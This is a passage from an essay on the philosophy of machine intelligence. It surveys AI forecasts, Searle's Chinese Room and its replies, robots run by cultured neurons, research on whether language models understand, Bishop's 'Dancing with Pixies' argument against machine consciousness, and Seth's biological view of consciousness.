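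| Metaculus, 2026 | About 1,900 site users | Conversation, model car, two kinds of test | 2032 |

Much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 may come from differing definitions. A machine could pass every part of the Metaculus test and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy. The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose to take part, and most of the researchers AI Impacts writes to don't reply.

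Most forecasts of general intelligence that have come due so far were too early. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good expected ultraintelligence by 2000, and the blurb of Warwick's book allowed for human-level robots by 2007. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Regardless of when they were made, more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Hinton made a narrower mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals, which still train radiologists, should stop because machines would be better within five years.

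On single intellectual tasks, however, people have often expected progress to be slower than it was. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates, in about 2050. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems.

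Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have also underestimated progress. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This record is some reason to think 2050 is too late, though people who underestimated progress in mathematics contests may not have overestimated how long it will take a machine to do every desk job.

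## The objection that a program does not understand

Searle's objection will still apply even if machines one day do everything these forecasters ask of them. He claimed that a computer wouldn't know what its answers meant, not that the answers would be bad.

### The Chinese Room

In a 1980 thought experiment, Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He speaks English, but Chinese writing is just squiggles to him. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese text, along with rules in English for matching symbols across batches by shape alone. The rules also tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (general knowledge about restaurants, say), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back his answers, and the rules the program.

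With good enough rules and enough practice, his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well, so nobody outside can tell that he handles the two languages differently. But he understands the English story about the hamburger, whereas in Chinese he doesn't even know that he is reading a story. He does just what a computer does when it runs the program, and this doesn't make him understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program can't be what makes anyone understand Chinese.

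He later condensed the argument into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as his "derivation from axioms":

- Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
- Minds have meanings. A thought about a hamburger is about something. (Philosophers call this property intentionality.)
- Handling symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
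- Therefore running a program is not enough, by itself, to give anything a mind.

The thought experiment supports the third premise. Searle insisted that it does not depend on the details of the Yale story program and applies to any simulation of mental life that a general-purpose computer could run, so it covers language models too.

Chalmers objects to the first premise, arguing that a program on paper is purely formal but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Teixeira (2021), in *Uma nota sobre o argumento do quarto chinês de John Searle*, compares the program to a recipe and the running program to a cake, and says Searle criticises the recipe as if it were the cake. Searle can answer that he was physically running the program himself, with paper and pencil, and still understood nothing. His critics then have to say what else in the room might understand.

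### Three replies

Supporters of the systems reply say that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook and the notes, just as a neuron is only one part of a Chinese speaker. Searle replies that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

The philosopher John Haugeland found a gap in this answer. Somebody who had memorised such a rulebook might resemble a patient with two personalities, Searle, who speaks English, and "Hao", who reads and writes Chinese. We could then conclude nothing about Hao from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues reply in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room* that Searle may laugh at a joke in English, but can follow the rules to give a perfect response to a Chinese joke without finding anything funny.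 This is true of Searle, but it does not settle whether Hao gets the joke, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Intuitions about a system this large are also hard to trust. Harré and Wang set up a real Chinese room for an experiment published in 1999, using only 13 characters. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce a single piece of a word, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one operation a second. Searle thought that more symbol-handling of the same kind makes no difference, and he may have been right, but imagining a man with a rulebook doesn't show that.

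According to the robot reply, handling symbols is not enough for understanding, and the symbols must also be connected to the world. If the computer controls a robot with a camera and arms, then hamburgers will cause its symbol for "hamburger". Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes him as saying that the reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking is not solely a matter of handling formal symbols. This second point is good, because anyone who thinks a program needs a robot body before it can understand has already given up the mind claim. The first point again depends on what the man inside understands, and Haugeland could say that the robot understands even if the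 man doesn't.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker understands Chinese, it seems arbitrary to deny that the copy does. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to the rulebook. The system gives the right answers, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues against neural networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people who pass symbols around, each knowing only a few of the rules. *Can computers ever be conscious?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, replies that one could say the same of the brain, since no single neuron understands anything.

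Nasuto and colleagues run into a similar difficulty. They argue that a processor understands its program no more than a stream understands its way downhill, because both just obey the laws of physics, but neurons also just obey those laws. They were answering the philosopher Margaret Boden, who had argued that a running program involves at least some meaning, because executing an instruction makes something happen in the machine, such as storing a number.

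Brains must therefore have something that the pipes lack. Searle took it to be an empirical fact that "causal features of the brain" produce intentionality, but he never identified these features, which is the weakest part of his position. Until somebody does, nobody can check whether a computer has them. He often pointed out that a simulated storm leaves everyone dry. A simulated calculator, however, really does add, and the dispute is about whether simulated understanding would likewise be real.

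Searle conceded that if a robot with a simulated brain acted like a person in every way, we would find it irresistible to attribute understanding to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He wrote that we would stop doing so once we found that it ran on a program, but his opponents see no reason to stop.

More than forty years of argument have not settled the matter, but philosophers lean towards Searle's view of the room. In a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), about two-thirds of respondents thought the room doesn't understand Chinese, and fewer than a fifth thought it does. Someone could deny that this room understands and still think a different program would, so the survey doesn't quite show a majority against the mind claim.

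### A robot with living neurons

Warwick answered critics like Searle with an experiment. If they think neurons are what matters, he could build a robot that uses them.

In *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain*, Warwick, Xydas and colleagues (2010) describe taking tissue from the cortex of rat embryos, separating the cells with enzymes, and placing about 100,000 neurons in a dish with a grid of 64 electrodes in its base. Within an hour the neurons began to extend towards nearby cells, and within a day a dense mat of connections covered the electrodes. The first electrical signals appeared after a week. Activity settled after about a month, and a culture stayed highly active until it was about three months old.

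The researchers looked for a usable route through the culture. They stimulated each electrode in turn, 16 times each, and searched for a pair in which cells near the second electrode responded to more than 60 per cent of pulses at the first, but to no more than 20 per cent of pulses at any other electrode. They linked this pair to a small wheeled robot. The robot drove forward until its ultrasonic sensor detected a wall about 30 centimetres away, and a computer then sent a pulse to the first electrode. If cells near the second electrode fired, the computer told the robot to turn. Sometimes the cells didn't fire, and at other times they fired without a pulse and the robot turned anyway. In a follow-up experiment, the firing rates at two electrodes set the speeds of the two wheels.

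The University of Reading's *Robot with a Biological Brain* (2008) announced that no human or computer controlled the robot, only its own brain. This is true only in a narrow sense. The cells determined when the robot turned, but people had chosen the two electrodes and decided what a signal at each would mean. If they had wired the second electrode to a horn, the same firing would have sounded it. To test the equipment, the team had also run the system with a simple electronic circuit in place of the cells. The circuit responded to every pulse, so steering away from a wall in this way did not require neurons.

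The robot learned very little. Learning was still an aim when the university made its announcement. Warwick later reported that the robot got better at avoiding walls as the pathways it used habitually grew stronger, but teaching it by reward and punishment was still at the research stage. In The Engineer's interview *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, he said that at times he was sure the robot was thinking about something else. He was more careful in print, writing that we can only guess whether a culture that responds unexpectedly does so intentionally.

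### Warwick's argument from the neurons

Warwick (2013), in *The disappearing human–machine divide*, restated an argument that he had built on these robots three years earlier. It is about consciousness, but Searle tied understanding so closely to consciousness that it covers both:

- Critics such as Searle hold that consciousness emerges once enough human neurons are densely connected.
- Laboratories already culture human neurons, and the cultures may grow to billions of cells.
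- A robot could then have as many human neurons as a person, with as many connections.
- Therefore these critics have no reason to say that such a robot couldn't be conscious.

A critic who objects to the robot's body has to be careful because, as Warwick points out, some people have no legs and get around on wheels, and nobody thinks less of their minds. A critic who objects to the robot's brain must still accept one made of human neurons if material is the test of a mind, or one that functions as a person's does if function is the test.

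The problem is the first premise. Searle held that *certain* brain processes produce understanding, which doesn't imply that enough neurons will. The human cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious and can talk. Evidently the arrangement of the cells matters a great deal, and 86 billion neurons grown together in a tank might be no more conscious than a cerebellum. If Warwick stipulated that the culture was organised like a human brain, his conclusion would be hard to resist, but it would show only that something very like a human brain can do what a human brain does.

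The culture would also have to be much larger, since a person has about 860,000 times as many neurons as the robot had. Warwick told The Engineer that he wanted millions of human neurons "walking around in the lab" within four or five years, and he expected three-dimensional cultures to reach about 30 million. However, cells in the middle of a thick clump starve unless it has something like blood vessels.

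### The zombie mouse

One of the robot's own builders rejected the argument. Slawomir Nasuto was a co-author of the 2010 paper on the experiment, and Bishop was by then at Goldsmiths in London. Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, maintain that a robot with living neurons is still in the Chinese Room. (An animat, in their usage, is a robot that cultured neurons control.)

Nasuto and Bishop point out that the man in Searle's Chinese room can't answer the question "Are you hungry?" The rulebook can tell him how Chinese symbols for outside objects go together, because that is a matter of statistics, but it can't tell him whether he is hungry. If the people outside locked the door, he would starve because he wouldn't know how to ask for food, even though his written Chinese is perfect. Nasuto and Bishop conclude that meaning has to be rooted in a creature's own bodily needs as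 well as in the world. The Soviet philosopher Andryushchenko had also traced thought to bodily needs in 1959. A network of cultured neurons controlling a robot has living cells, but avoiding a wall does nothing for them, since technicians feed them whether or not the robot crashes.

Nasuto and Bishop's main argument builds on an experiment published in 2007, in which Karl Deisseroth's group made cells in a mouse's brain sensitive to light and then shone light on its right motor cortex. The mouse, which had been exploring freely, began turning left repeatedly and went back to exploring when the light went off. Nasuto and Bishop imagine a much more refined version, in which light drives the mouse's brain through whatever activity a rulebook specifies, so that the mouse presses levers to give correct answers about a Chinese story. This "zombie mouse" has a complete brain and body and real needs,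 but nobody would expect it to understand the story. If a whole animal doesn't come to understand by following imposed rules, a dish of neurons trained in the same way won't either.

This is a good answer to the view that running a program on neurons would make the program understand. It is less effective against Warwick, because his future culture wouldn't have to run anybody's program. A brain that organised itself over years of contact with the world, as a child's does, would be nothing like a mouse under a laser. Nasuto and colleagues limit their conclusion to hybrids "as currently engineered". They think real understanding needs a living body that regulates itself, while Warwick thinks many kinds of body might do. In *Cyborgs and I* he agrees that consciousness probably requires some kind of body, and suggests that his cultures might become conscious "in a limited way" if they had more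 to sense and do.

### Does biology count against Searle?

Teixeira uses Warwick's work against Searle. Searle called his position biological naturalism, the view that the mind is a biological feature of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach. Teixeira imagines a donated human brain that survives in a vat and controls a robot body. By Searle's account, this brain should keep its power to produce meaning. Teixeira writes that if it replaced the man in the Chinese Room, Searle's argument would fail, without contradicting his belief that consciousness depends on living matter.

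He anticipates the objection that the mind is spread through the whole body, and answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's joke that a surgeon reattaching a severed hand would then have to anaesthetise the hand as well as the patient. But the joke doesn't answer Nasuto and Bishop, who claim that a brain needs a living body to look after, not that a hand has a share of the mind.

Teixeira is probably right that his machine would understand. Searle could have agreed, because his argument was about programs, and the donated brain doesn't understand by running one. As The NESS (2015) points out, the Chinese Room thought experiment supports the claim that processing information isn't enough for understanding, but not the claim that neurons are necessary. Robots with living neurons are therefore a problem for people who cite the Chinese Room as proof that no machine can understand, but not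 for Searle, who held that some machines can think.

Even if a culture of neurons understood something, that might not show that a computer could. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between a role and whatever fills it. In the brain, for example, passing a signal from one neuron to the next is a role, and particular chemicals fill it. A chip could understand if understanding depends only on roles, but not if it depends on the chemicals. A culture that understood would have both, so it would not be evidence for either view. The blog adds that whatever fills a role is itself made of smaller parts with their own roles, and that the two sides may actually disagree about which level matters.

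Someone who thinks neurons can support consciousness but silicon can't needs a principle such as the one Saad formulates in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, that being conscious requires having biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. Tait, in *Artificial Biological Intelligence*, notes that such objections target the hardware, and asks what would happen if AI software ran on living cells. Living cells might satisfy a critic who objects to silicon, but not Searle, who objects to the software. He would regard a mouse controlled by such a system as another zombie, which behaves like a mouse but isn't conscious.

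### From Pong to neurons for sale

Later experiments have gone beyond avoiding walls. According to Philosophy News, researchers in Melbourne reported in late 2022 that they had connected rodent and human neurons to a silicon chip and let them play the video game Pong. The system, DishBrain, had about 800,000 cells. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Rallies got longer within minutes, and cultures without this feedback didn't improve in the same way.

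So the cells adjusted their activity to its results, which the Reading robot's cells had hardly done. The team also claimed that DishBrain met a formal definition of sentience, but the definition required little more than responding adaptively to sensory signals. Thirty researchers objected to the claim in a letter to *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, took the team's theory more seriously than its critics did. In that theory, brain cells try to avoid unpredictable input, and the experiment delivered such input after every miss. They warned that, if the theory is correct, the design risks creating artificial suffering.

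Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, began selling a neuron-based computer called the CL1 in 2025 for about $35,000. It keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months, and customers can also use the machines over the internet. In early 2026, New Scientist reported that an independent developer had got neurons on one of these chips to play the shooting game *Doom* in about a week. The neurons did better than random firing but far worse than a good human player. An ordinary machine-learning program translated the game into pulses and the firing into moves, so some of the learning may have happened in the program rather than the cells.

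In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trained small clumps of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole. When an algorithm chose the training signals based on a clump's performance, the clump reached the researchers' standard in nearly half of its training cycles, compared with fewer than one in twenty when the signals were random. The clumps lost the skill after resting for less than an hour.

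These devices are impressive as biology, but they are far from testing Warwick's argument. Even 800,000 neurons are only about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain. People also still decide what the signals mean and which results count as success, and Nasuto and Bishop objected to that arrangement.

### Do language models understand?

Older objections to thinking machines set a limit on what machines could do. In 1637 Descartes argued that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Madden, in *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*, thinks that language models still fall short of the flexibility Descartes had in mind, but admits that anyone who grades college essays now finds it hard to tell which ones a person wrote. Searle's argument does not challenge the claim about capability, since he begins by granting that the program's answers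 are as good as a native speaker's.

Some of the arguments around the Chinese Room would limit performance if they were correct. Teixeira writes that a system can't pick out relevant information and use it to plan unless the information already means something to it. Language models routinely pick out relevant information, so either it means something to them or Teixeira is wrong. Neither possibility undermines the capability claim. The question about hunger doesn't set much of a limit either. A robot can measure its battery and report that it needs charging, but Nasuto and Bishop object that the report would express no real need.

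When AI researchers argue about whether language models understand, they usually mean whether a model has a usable internal picture of its subject or only a stock of phrases that tend to go together, a difference that tests can detect. In a 2022 survey taken before ChatGPT's release, 480 researchers in language processing were evenly divided, with 51 per cent agreeing that a model trained only on text could one day understand language in some non-trivial sense.

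Since then, researchers have learned to look inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity inside the model that represented Texas, although the sentence didn't mention Texas. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model was therefore working out the answer in two steps rather than just reciting a sentence from its training text.

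The same study found something less flattering. To add 36 and 59, the model used one process to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. Asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. It could add, but its explanation came from what people write about addition. (People are often wrong about how they think, too.)

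*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues from findings like these that the claim that the models rely only on superficial statistics is no longer tenable. It also stresses that the models combine real structure with a jumble of shortcuts, so their understanding, if they have any, is unlike ours.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the shortcuts. The models tested defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time but often failed to apply them. One model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Brooks's warning about the frisbee program applies here too, since a person who can explain a rhyme scheme can almost always use one. All the models in the study are now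 out of date, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Another experiment shows that a network can make good predictions without learning the principle behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the type used in language models on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions very well. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Kepler also described the orbits before Newton explained them, so the network's failure is understandable, but a scientist needs to be able to find such explanations.

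By February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues were arguing in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They rejected the charge that the models are mere parrots, partly because the models solve new problems. Their critics can point to the failures with rhymes and planets. Both kinds of evidence help in judging how far to trust a model with unfamiliar work, but neither would have changed Searle's mind. He would have regarded the pattern for Texas as another symbol handled without understanding, like those in his Chinese room, and he would have said that getting every rhyme right does not make a model understand poetry any better.

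## The objection that a program cannot be conscious

Bishop also argued that no program can make a computer conscious, that is, able to have experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. Some roboticists thought that robots were already conscious to some degree. Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, cites Warwick's claim that existing robots were "as conscious as a slug". Bishop replies with his argument about the cup of tea, which he calls Dancing with Pixies.

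### From a robot to a cup of tea

The argument goes like this:

- Suppose that a robot has experiences purely because its computer runs the right program.
- Over a fixed period, with known input, the program takes the computer through one fixed sequence of states.
- Almost any physical object goes through the same sequence over that period, if we label its states suitably.
- So almost any physical object has the robot's experiences.
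- That is absurd, so the robot does not have experiences purely because of its program.

Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* (2002) starts from a simple machine of Turing's, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. A robot's program could work the same way. Suppose it has three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, and checks the robot's camera once a second. If the camera shows red, the program moves to the next state, going from Q3 back to Q1. Otherwise it stays where it is. The program has six rules, two for each state, but if a red square sits in front of the camera for the whole run, it uses only three of them.

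Next to the robot is a counter, like the mileage counter in a car, which goes up by one every second and doesn't repeat. There is also a cup of tea.

| Second | Robot's program | Counter | Cup of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | C1 | S1 |
| 2 | Q2 | C2 | S2 |
| 3 | Q3 | C3 | S3 |
| 4 | Q1 | C4 | S4 |
| 5 | Q2 | C5 | S5 |
| 6 | Q3 | C6 | S6 |

Now let "Q1" mean "C1 or C4", "Q2" mean "C2 or C5", and "Q3" mean "C3 or C6". With these labels, the counter goes through Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2, Q3, just as the robot's program does, and each state reliably causes the next.

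Bishop defends this apparent cheating by pointing out that ordinary computers need labels too. In one common type of circuit, five volts means "true" and zero means "false". In a standard for connecting computers to other equipment, a positive voltage means "false" and a negative one means "true". You can't tell which value a voltage stands for unless you know the convention.

The step from the counter to the tea comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who did much to found functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, but later turned against it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that outside gravity and radiation constantly affect any ordinary object, so its complete physical state never repeats exactly. The tea's states S1 to S6 are therefore all different, and we can label them as we labelled the counter's.

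Putnam concluded that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Bishop needs only the weaker claim that every such object matches one run of one program. His argument also covers language models, because a model follows a single sequence of steps once its input text and random numbers are fixed.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had complained that this sort of labelling isn't science, because you can only choose the labels once you know what the program did. Bishop's answer is to run the robot twice from the same starting state with the same input. Before the second run, you already know which states will come up, so you can label the tea in advance. The robot does the same thing both times, and its experiences can hardly depend on whether somebody has worked out a table of labels.

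### What else a program has to do

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that many objects go through the right sequence of states, but he denies that this amounts to running the program, because a system that runs a program must also be set up so that it *would* have gone into the right states if its input had been different. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

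The counter fails this test. If you take the red square away after three seconds, the robot's program stays in Q3, but the counter moves on to C4, which we labelled Q1. Their states matched only while the square was there. Chalmers compares such a system to a wind-up toy, or to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same states as he does but would not be thinking.

More elaborate labels can get round this for a program whose states have no parts, as long as the object records all its inputs and gives the right outputs. But the states of a real program have many parts that affect one another, such as the separate locations in a computer's memory. Chalmers therefore requires each part of the program's state to correspond to a distinct part of the object. An object that lacks the right connections between its parts could meet this requirement only if every part recorded the previous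 state of all the others. With three parts, these records triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original size after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible object runs a complex program by accident.

One object can still run several programs at once. In *Computation implementation cognition*, Shagrir treats such cases as a difficulty for accounts like Chalmers's, because the object might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two suitable AI programs would probably have two minds. That is strange, but it is a much weaker claim than that every ordinary object has a mind.

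### Deleting the unused branches

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) grants that the counter wouldn't respond properly to other inputs. He asks why this should affect what a robot experiences while it looks at a red square.

Bishop begins with a robot that meets Chalmers's conditions and, by assumption, has a vivid experience of red. He then deletes every branch of its program that the robot doesn't take. In the three-state program, "go from Q1 to Q2 if the camera shows red, otherwise stay" becomes "go from Q1 to Q2". The camera shows red throughout, so the robot does exactly what it would have done with the original program. Two more deletions leave a program that goes round its three states whatever the camera shows, like the counter. A realistic program would need vastly more deletions, but none would change what happens during the run.

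If the robot has no experience at the end, its experience must have faded or vanished along the way, even though each deletion removed only something that never happened. Bishop finds this incredible. He is using one of Chalmers's own arguments against him. Chalmers had imagined replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, and had argued that the person's experience couldn't plausibly fade in the process.

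Chalmers objected, in discussion with Bishop, that the deletions turn the robot into a clockwork toy, which his chips don't do to the brain. Bishop replied by imagining a robot whose faulty camera always delivers a picture of a red square. This robot doesn't respond to the colours around it either, but its program runs as usual on the same data, so its experience should be the same, like a hallucination. The example is weaker than it looks because the program behind the faulty camera would still respond to a different picture if one got through, unlike the program without branches. Chalmers had already made this point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex.

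Bishop also says that an experience which depended on unused instructions would involve a form of dualism. This goes too far, because deleting an instruction changes the computer's memory, which is a physical change. A bridge can be strong enough for a forty-tonne lorry even if no lorry ever crosses it, and that strength is a physical property. It is still puzzling why an unused capacity should affect how red looks. In 1996 Chalmers mentioned a similar puzzle, raised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, but did not resolve it.

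*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulation that makes the puzzle harder to avoid. The simulated brain has five neurons in its visual cortex. Green light makes all five fire, while red or blue light makes only one fire. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage during green light, then attached to each neuron a device that would inject current whenever the voltage departed from the recording. When they showed green light again, the devices had nothing to correct and injected no current, so the neurons affected one another just as before. But the network could no longer respond differently to red light, because the devices would have forced it back to the green pattern.

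If consciousness depends on computation, and computation includes the responses to other colours, then devices that do nothing can alter what a brain experiences. Because of the simulation, critics can no longer reply that Bishop had to tamper with the robot's program, though it isn't evidence about whether five neurons feel anything. Supporters of integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, can accept the odd conclusion that inactive devices affect experience. They hold that consciousness depends on what a system's parts *could* do to one another, so even a brain whose neurons are all silent might be highly conscious.

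### What each side has to believe

Someone who follows Chalmers has to believe that experience depends partly on what a system would have done with input it never received. Bishop has to believe that it depends only on what actually happens, and that the same things relevant to experience happen in the tea as in the robot once we have labelled the tea's states.

This last belief seems to me the least secure, because the deletions don't take us all the way from the robot to the tea.

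Even without its unused branches, the robot's computer has separate parts that act on one another, such as memory locations whose contents determine what the processor does next. The tea has only a series of overall states that somebody has matched to the robot's. Someone who thinks a program can be conscious could therefore agree that unused branches don't matter, hold that the stripped-down robot still sees red, and deny that the tea sees anything. They would have to give up the idea that only the sequence of states matters.

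Bishop must also reject panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in matter. *Dancing pixies* (2009), a blog review of his argument, notes that some readers would take the argument as a reason to accept panpsychism, and that he spends little time on why they shouldn't. But the panpsychism in his argument is much stranger than the ordinary kind, which might give an electron some very dim experience. On Bishop's reasoning, the tea would have the experiences of every possible conscious program at once, including your toothache if a program could produce it, and few panpsychists would accept that.

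### Aleksander's design principles

Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, treated consciousness as something to build. In *Impossible Minds* (1996), he proposed that sensations are patterns of firing in a neural state machine, a network whose next state depends on its present state and its input. The idea descends from the networks of McCulloch and Pitts, and it describes just the kind of machine that Bishop's argument is about. In 2003 Aleksander and Barry Dunmall set out five principles, which they called axioms, for a minimally conscious machine:

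- **Depiction.** It has inner states that represent the world around it, with things in their places.
- **Imagination.** It can recall or invent such states when nothing outside is causing them.
- **Attention.** It can select what to depict or imagine.
- **Planning.** It can run through imagined sequences of events to choose what to do.
- **Emotion.** It has states that evaluate its plans and so help to decide between them.

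Aleksander looked for a mechanism behind each principle. For depiction, a network can combine the picture from a camera with the signals that point the camera, so its inner picture of a cup stays in the same place when the camera turns. For imagination, the network can feed its state back to itself to keep the picture after the cup is gone.

Engineers can check whether a machine has these mechanisms, which is an advantage over arguing about robots in general. But a machine could have all five and feel nothing, unless Aleksander was correct to assume that certain firing patterns are themselves sensations. Bishop's argument challenges that assumption. Aleksander could answer that depiction requires the world to cause the inner state, and that the red square doesn't cause anything in the counter. He would then face the same question as Chalmers about the unused branches.

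Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used a similar method in 2023, with 14 indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. They adopted computationalism as a working assumption, so their result can't persuade anyone who rejects it, as Bishop does.

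### Seth's argument from living bodies

Cybernetics also inspired a case against conscious programs. Ashby thought that a brain's basic task is to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within the limits needed for life, much as his homeostat kept its needles near the centre. The neuroscientist Anil Seth builds on this idea. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the body's condition and acts to keep it stable, and that emotions and the basic sense of being a self are how this regulation feels from the inside.

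Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on life. You can move a program to another computer because it is separate from the hardware. A brain has no such division, because a neuron's activity changes its structure. The neuron must also keep rebuilding itself to survive, whereas a program that models blood sugar can keep running even if the modelled level falls to zero.

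This also challenges Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, which assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. If a neuron's metabolism contributes to experience, a chip that copies only the neuron's signals would lack that contribution.

Seth doesn't appeal to a special life force, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical reading of the article, notes that he is open to conscious AI outside today's dominant designs if it is "in some relevant sense alive". Unlike Bishop, he doesn't claim that the idea of a conscious program leads to an absurdity.

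Regulation can't be sufficient for consciousness, since the homeostat regulated itself and presumably felt nothing, and the brain still controls the heartbeat during dreamless sleep. Seth's case depends on life being *necessary* for consciousness, and the evidence for that is thin. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it is also made of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't treat carbon as essential. We need a further reason to think that metabolism matters and carbon doesn't. His account of emotion and the self provides one, though it fits feeling hungry better than seeing a red square.

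### Does intelligence need consciousness?

Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, which separates it from consciousness. If he is right about both intelligence and consciousness, a program could match people at every intellectual task without experiencing anything.

Bishop uses the same distinction to answer Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing and mathematics at Keele University. Fletcher objected that a machine doesn't recognise a word just by going through the right states once, because it must also respond correctly to other words. Bishop replied that recognising a word and having an experience are different properties, and that only recognition might require the right responses to other input. His argument therefore doesn't imply that the tea has any of the robot's abilities or that the robot lacks them.

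Searle held that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On that view, a machine that can't be conscious has no thoughts, and many people would then refuse to call it intelligent. This is a reason not to use the word, but it doesn't imply that the machine would do any job worse than a person.

A more practical argument is that consciousness seems to do something useful in people. According to global workspace theory, a leading theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. People with blindsight have lost conscious vision in part or all of their visual field through brain damage, but they can still do a lot without it. In 2008 researchers reported that one such man had walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any. But people with blindsight seldom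 use what they can't consciously see unless prompted, so they seem to have lost part of their ability to act on it.

This suggests that a machine needs some way to share information among its parts. If consciousness is just the right kind of information sharing, a machine that matched human intelligence might be conscious as a result. If consciousness requires something more, such as a living body, engineers may be able to build the sharing without the experience. Either way, the usefulness of consciousness in people doesn't show that machines will fail to match human intelligence.

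Experience might still help with particular tasks. Someone who has lost a parent can draw on that memory when comforting a friend, while a machine without experiences would have to rely on what people have said and written about grief. If that is a serious handicap, it should be apparent when people compare machines with good counsellors. Bishop's argument gives no reason to expect such a handicap, because his robot reports the red square correctly whether or not it sees red.

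## The objection from mathematical insight

Bishop's third obstacle, the lack of mathematical insight, is the only one defined by a task machines supposedly can't do. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he took it from Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had made a similar case in 1961. Penrose and Lucas both built on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

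### Gödel's first theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can always check whether a given text is a proof in the system. By Gödel's theorem, a formal system that never contradicts itself and can handle basic arithmetic can't settle every question about whole numbers.

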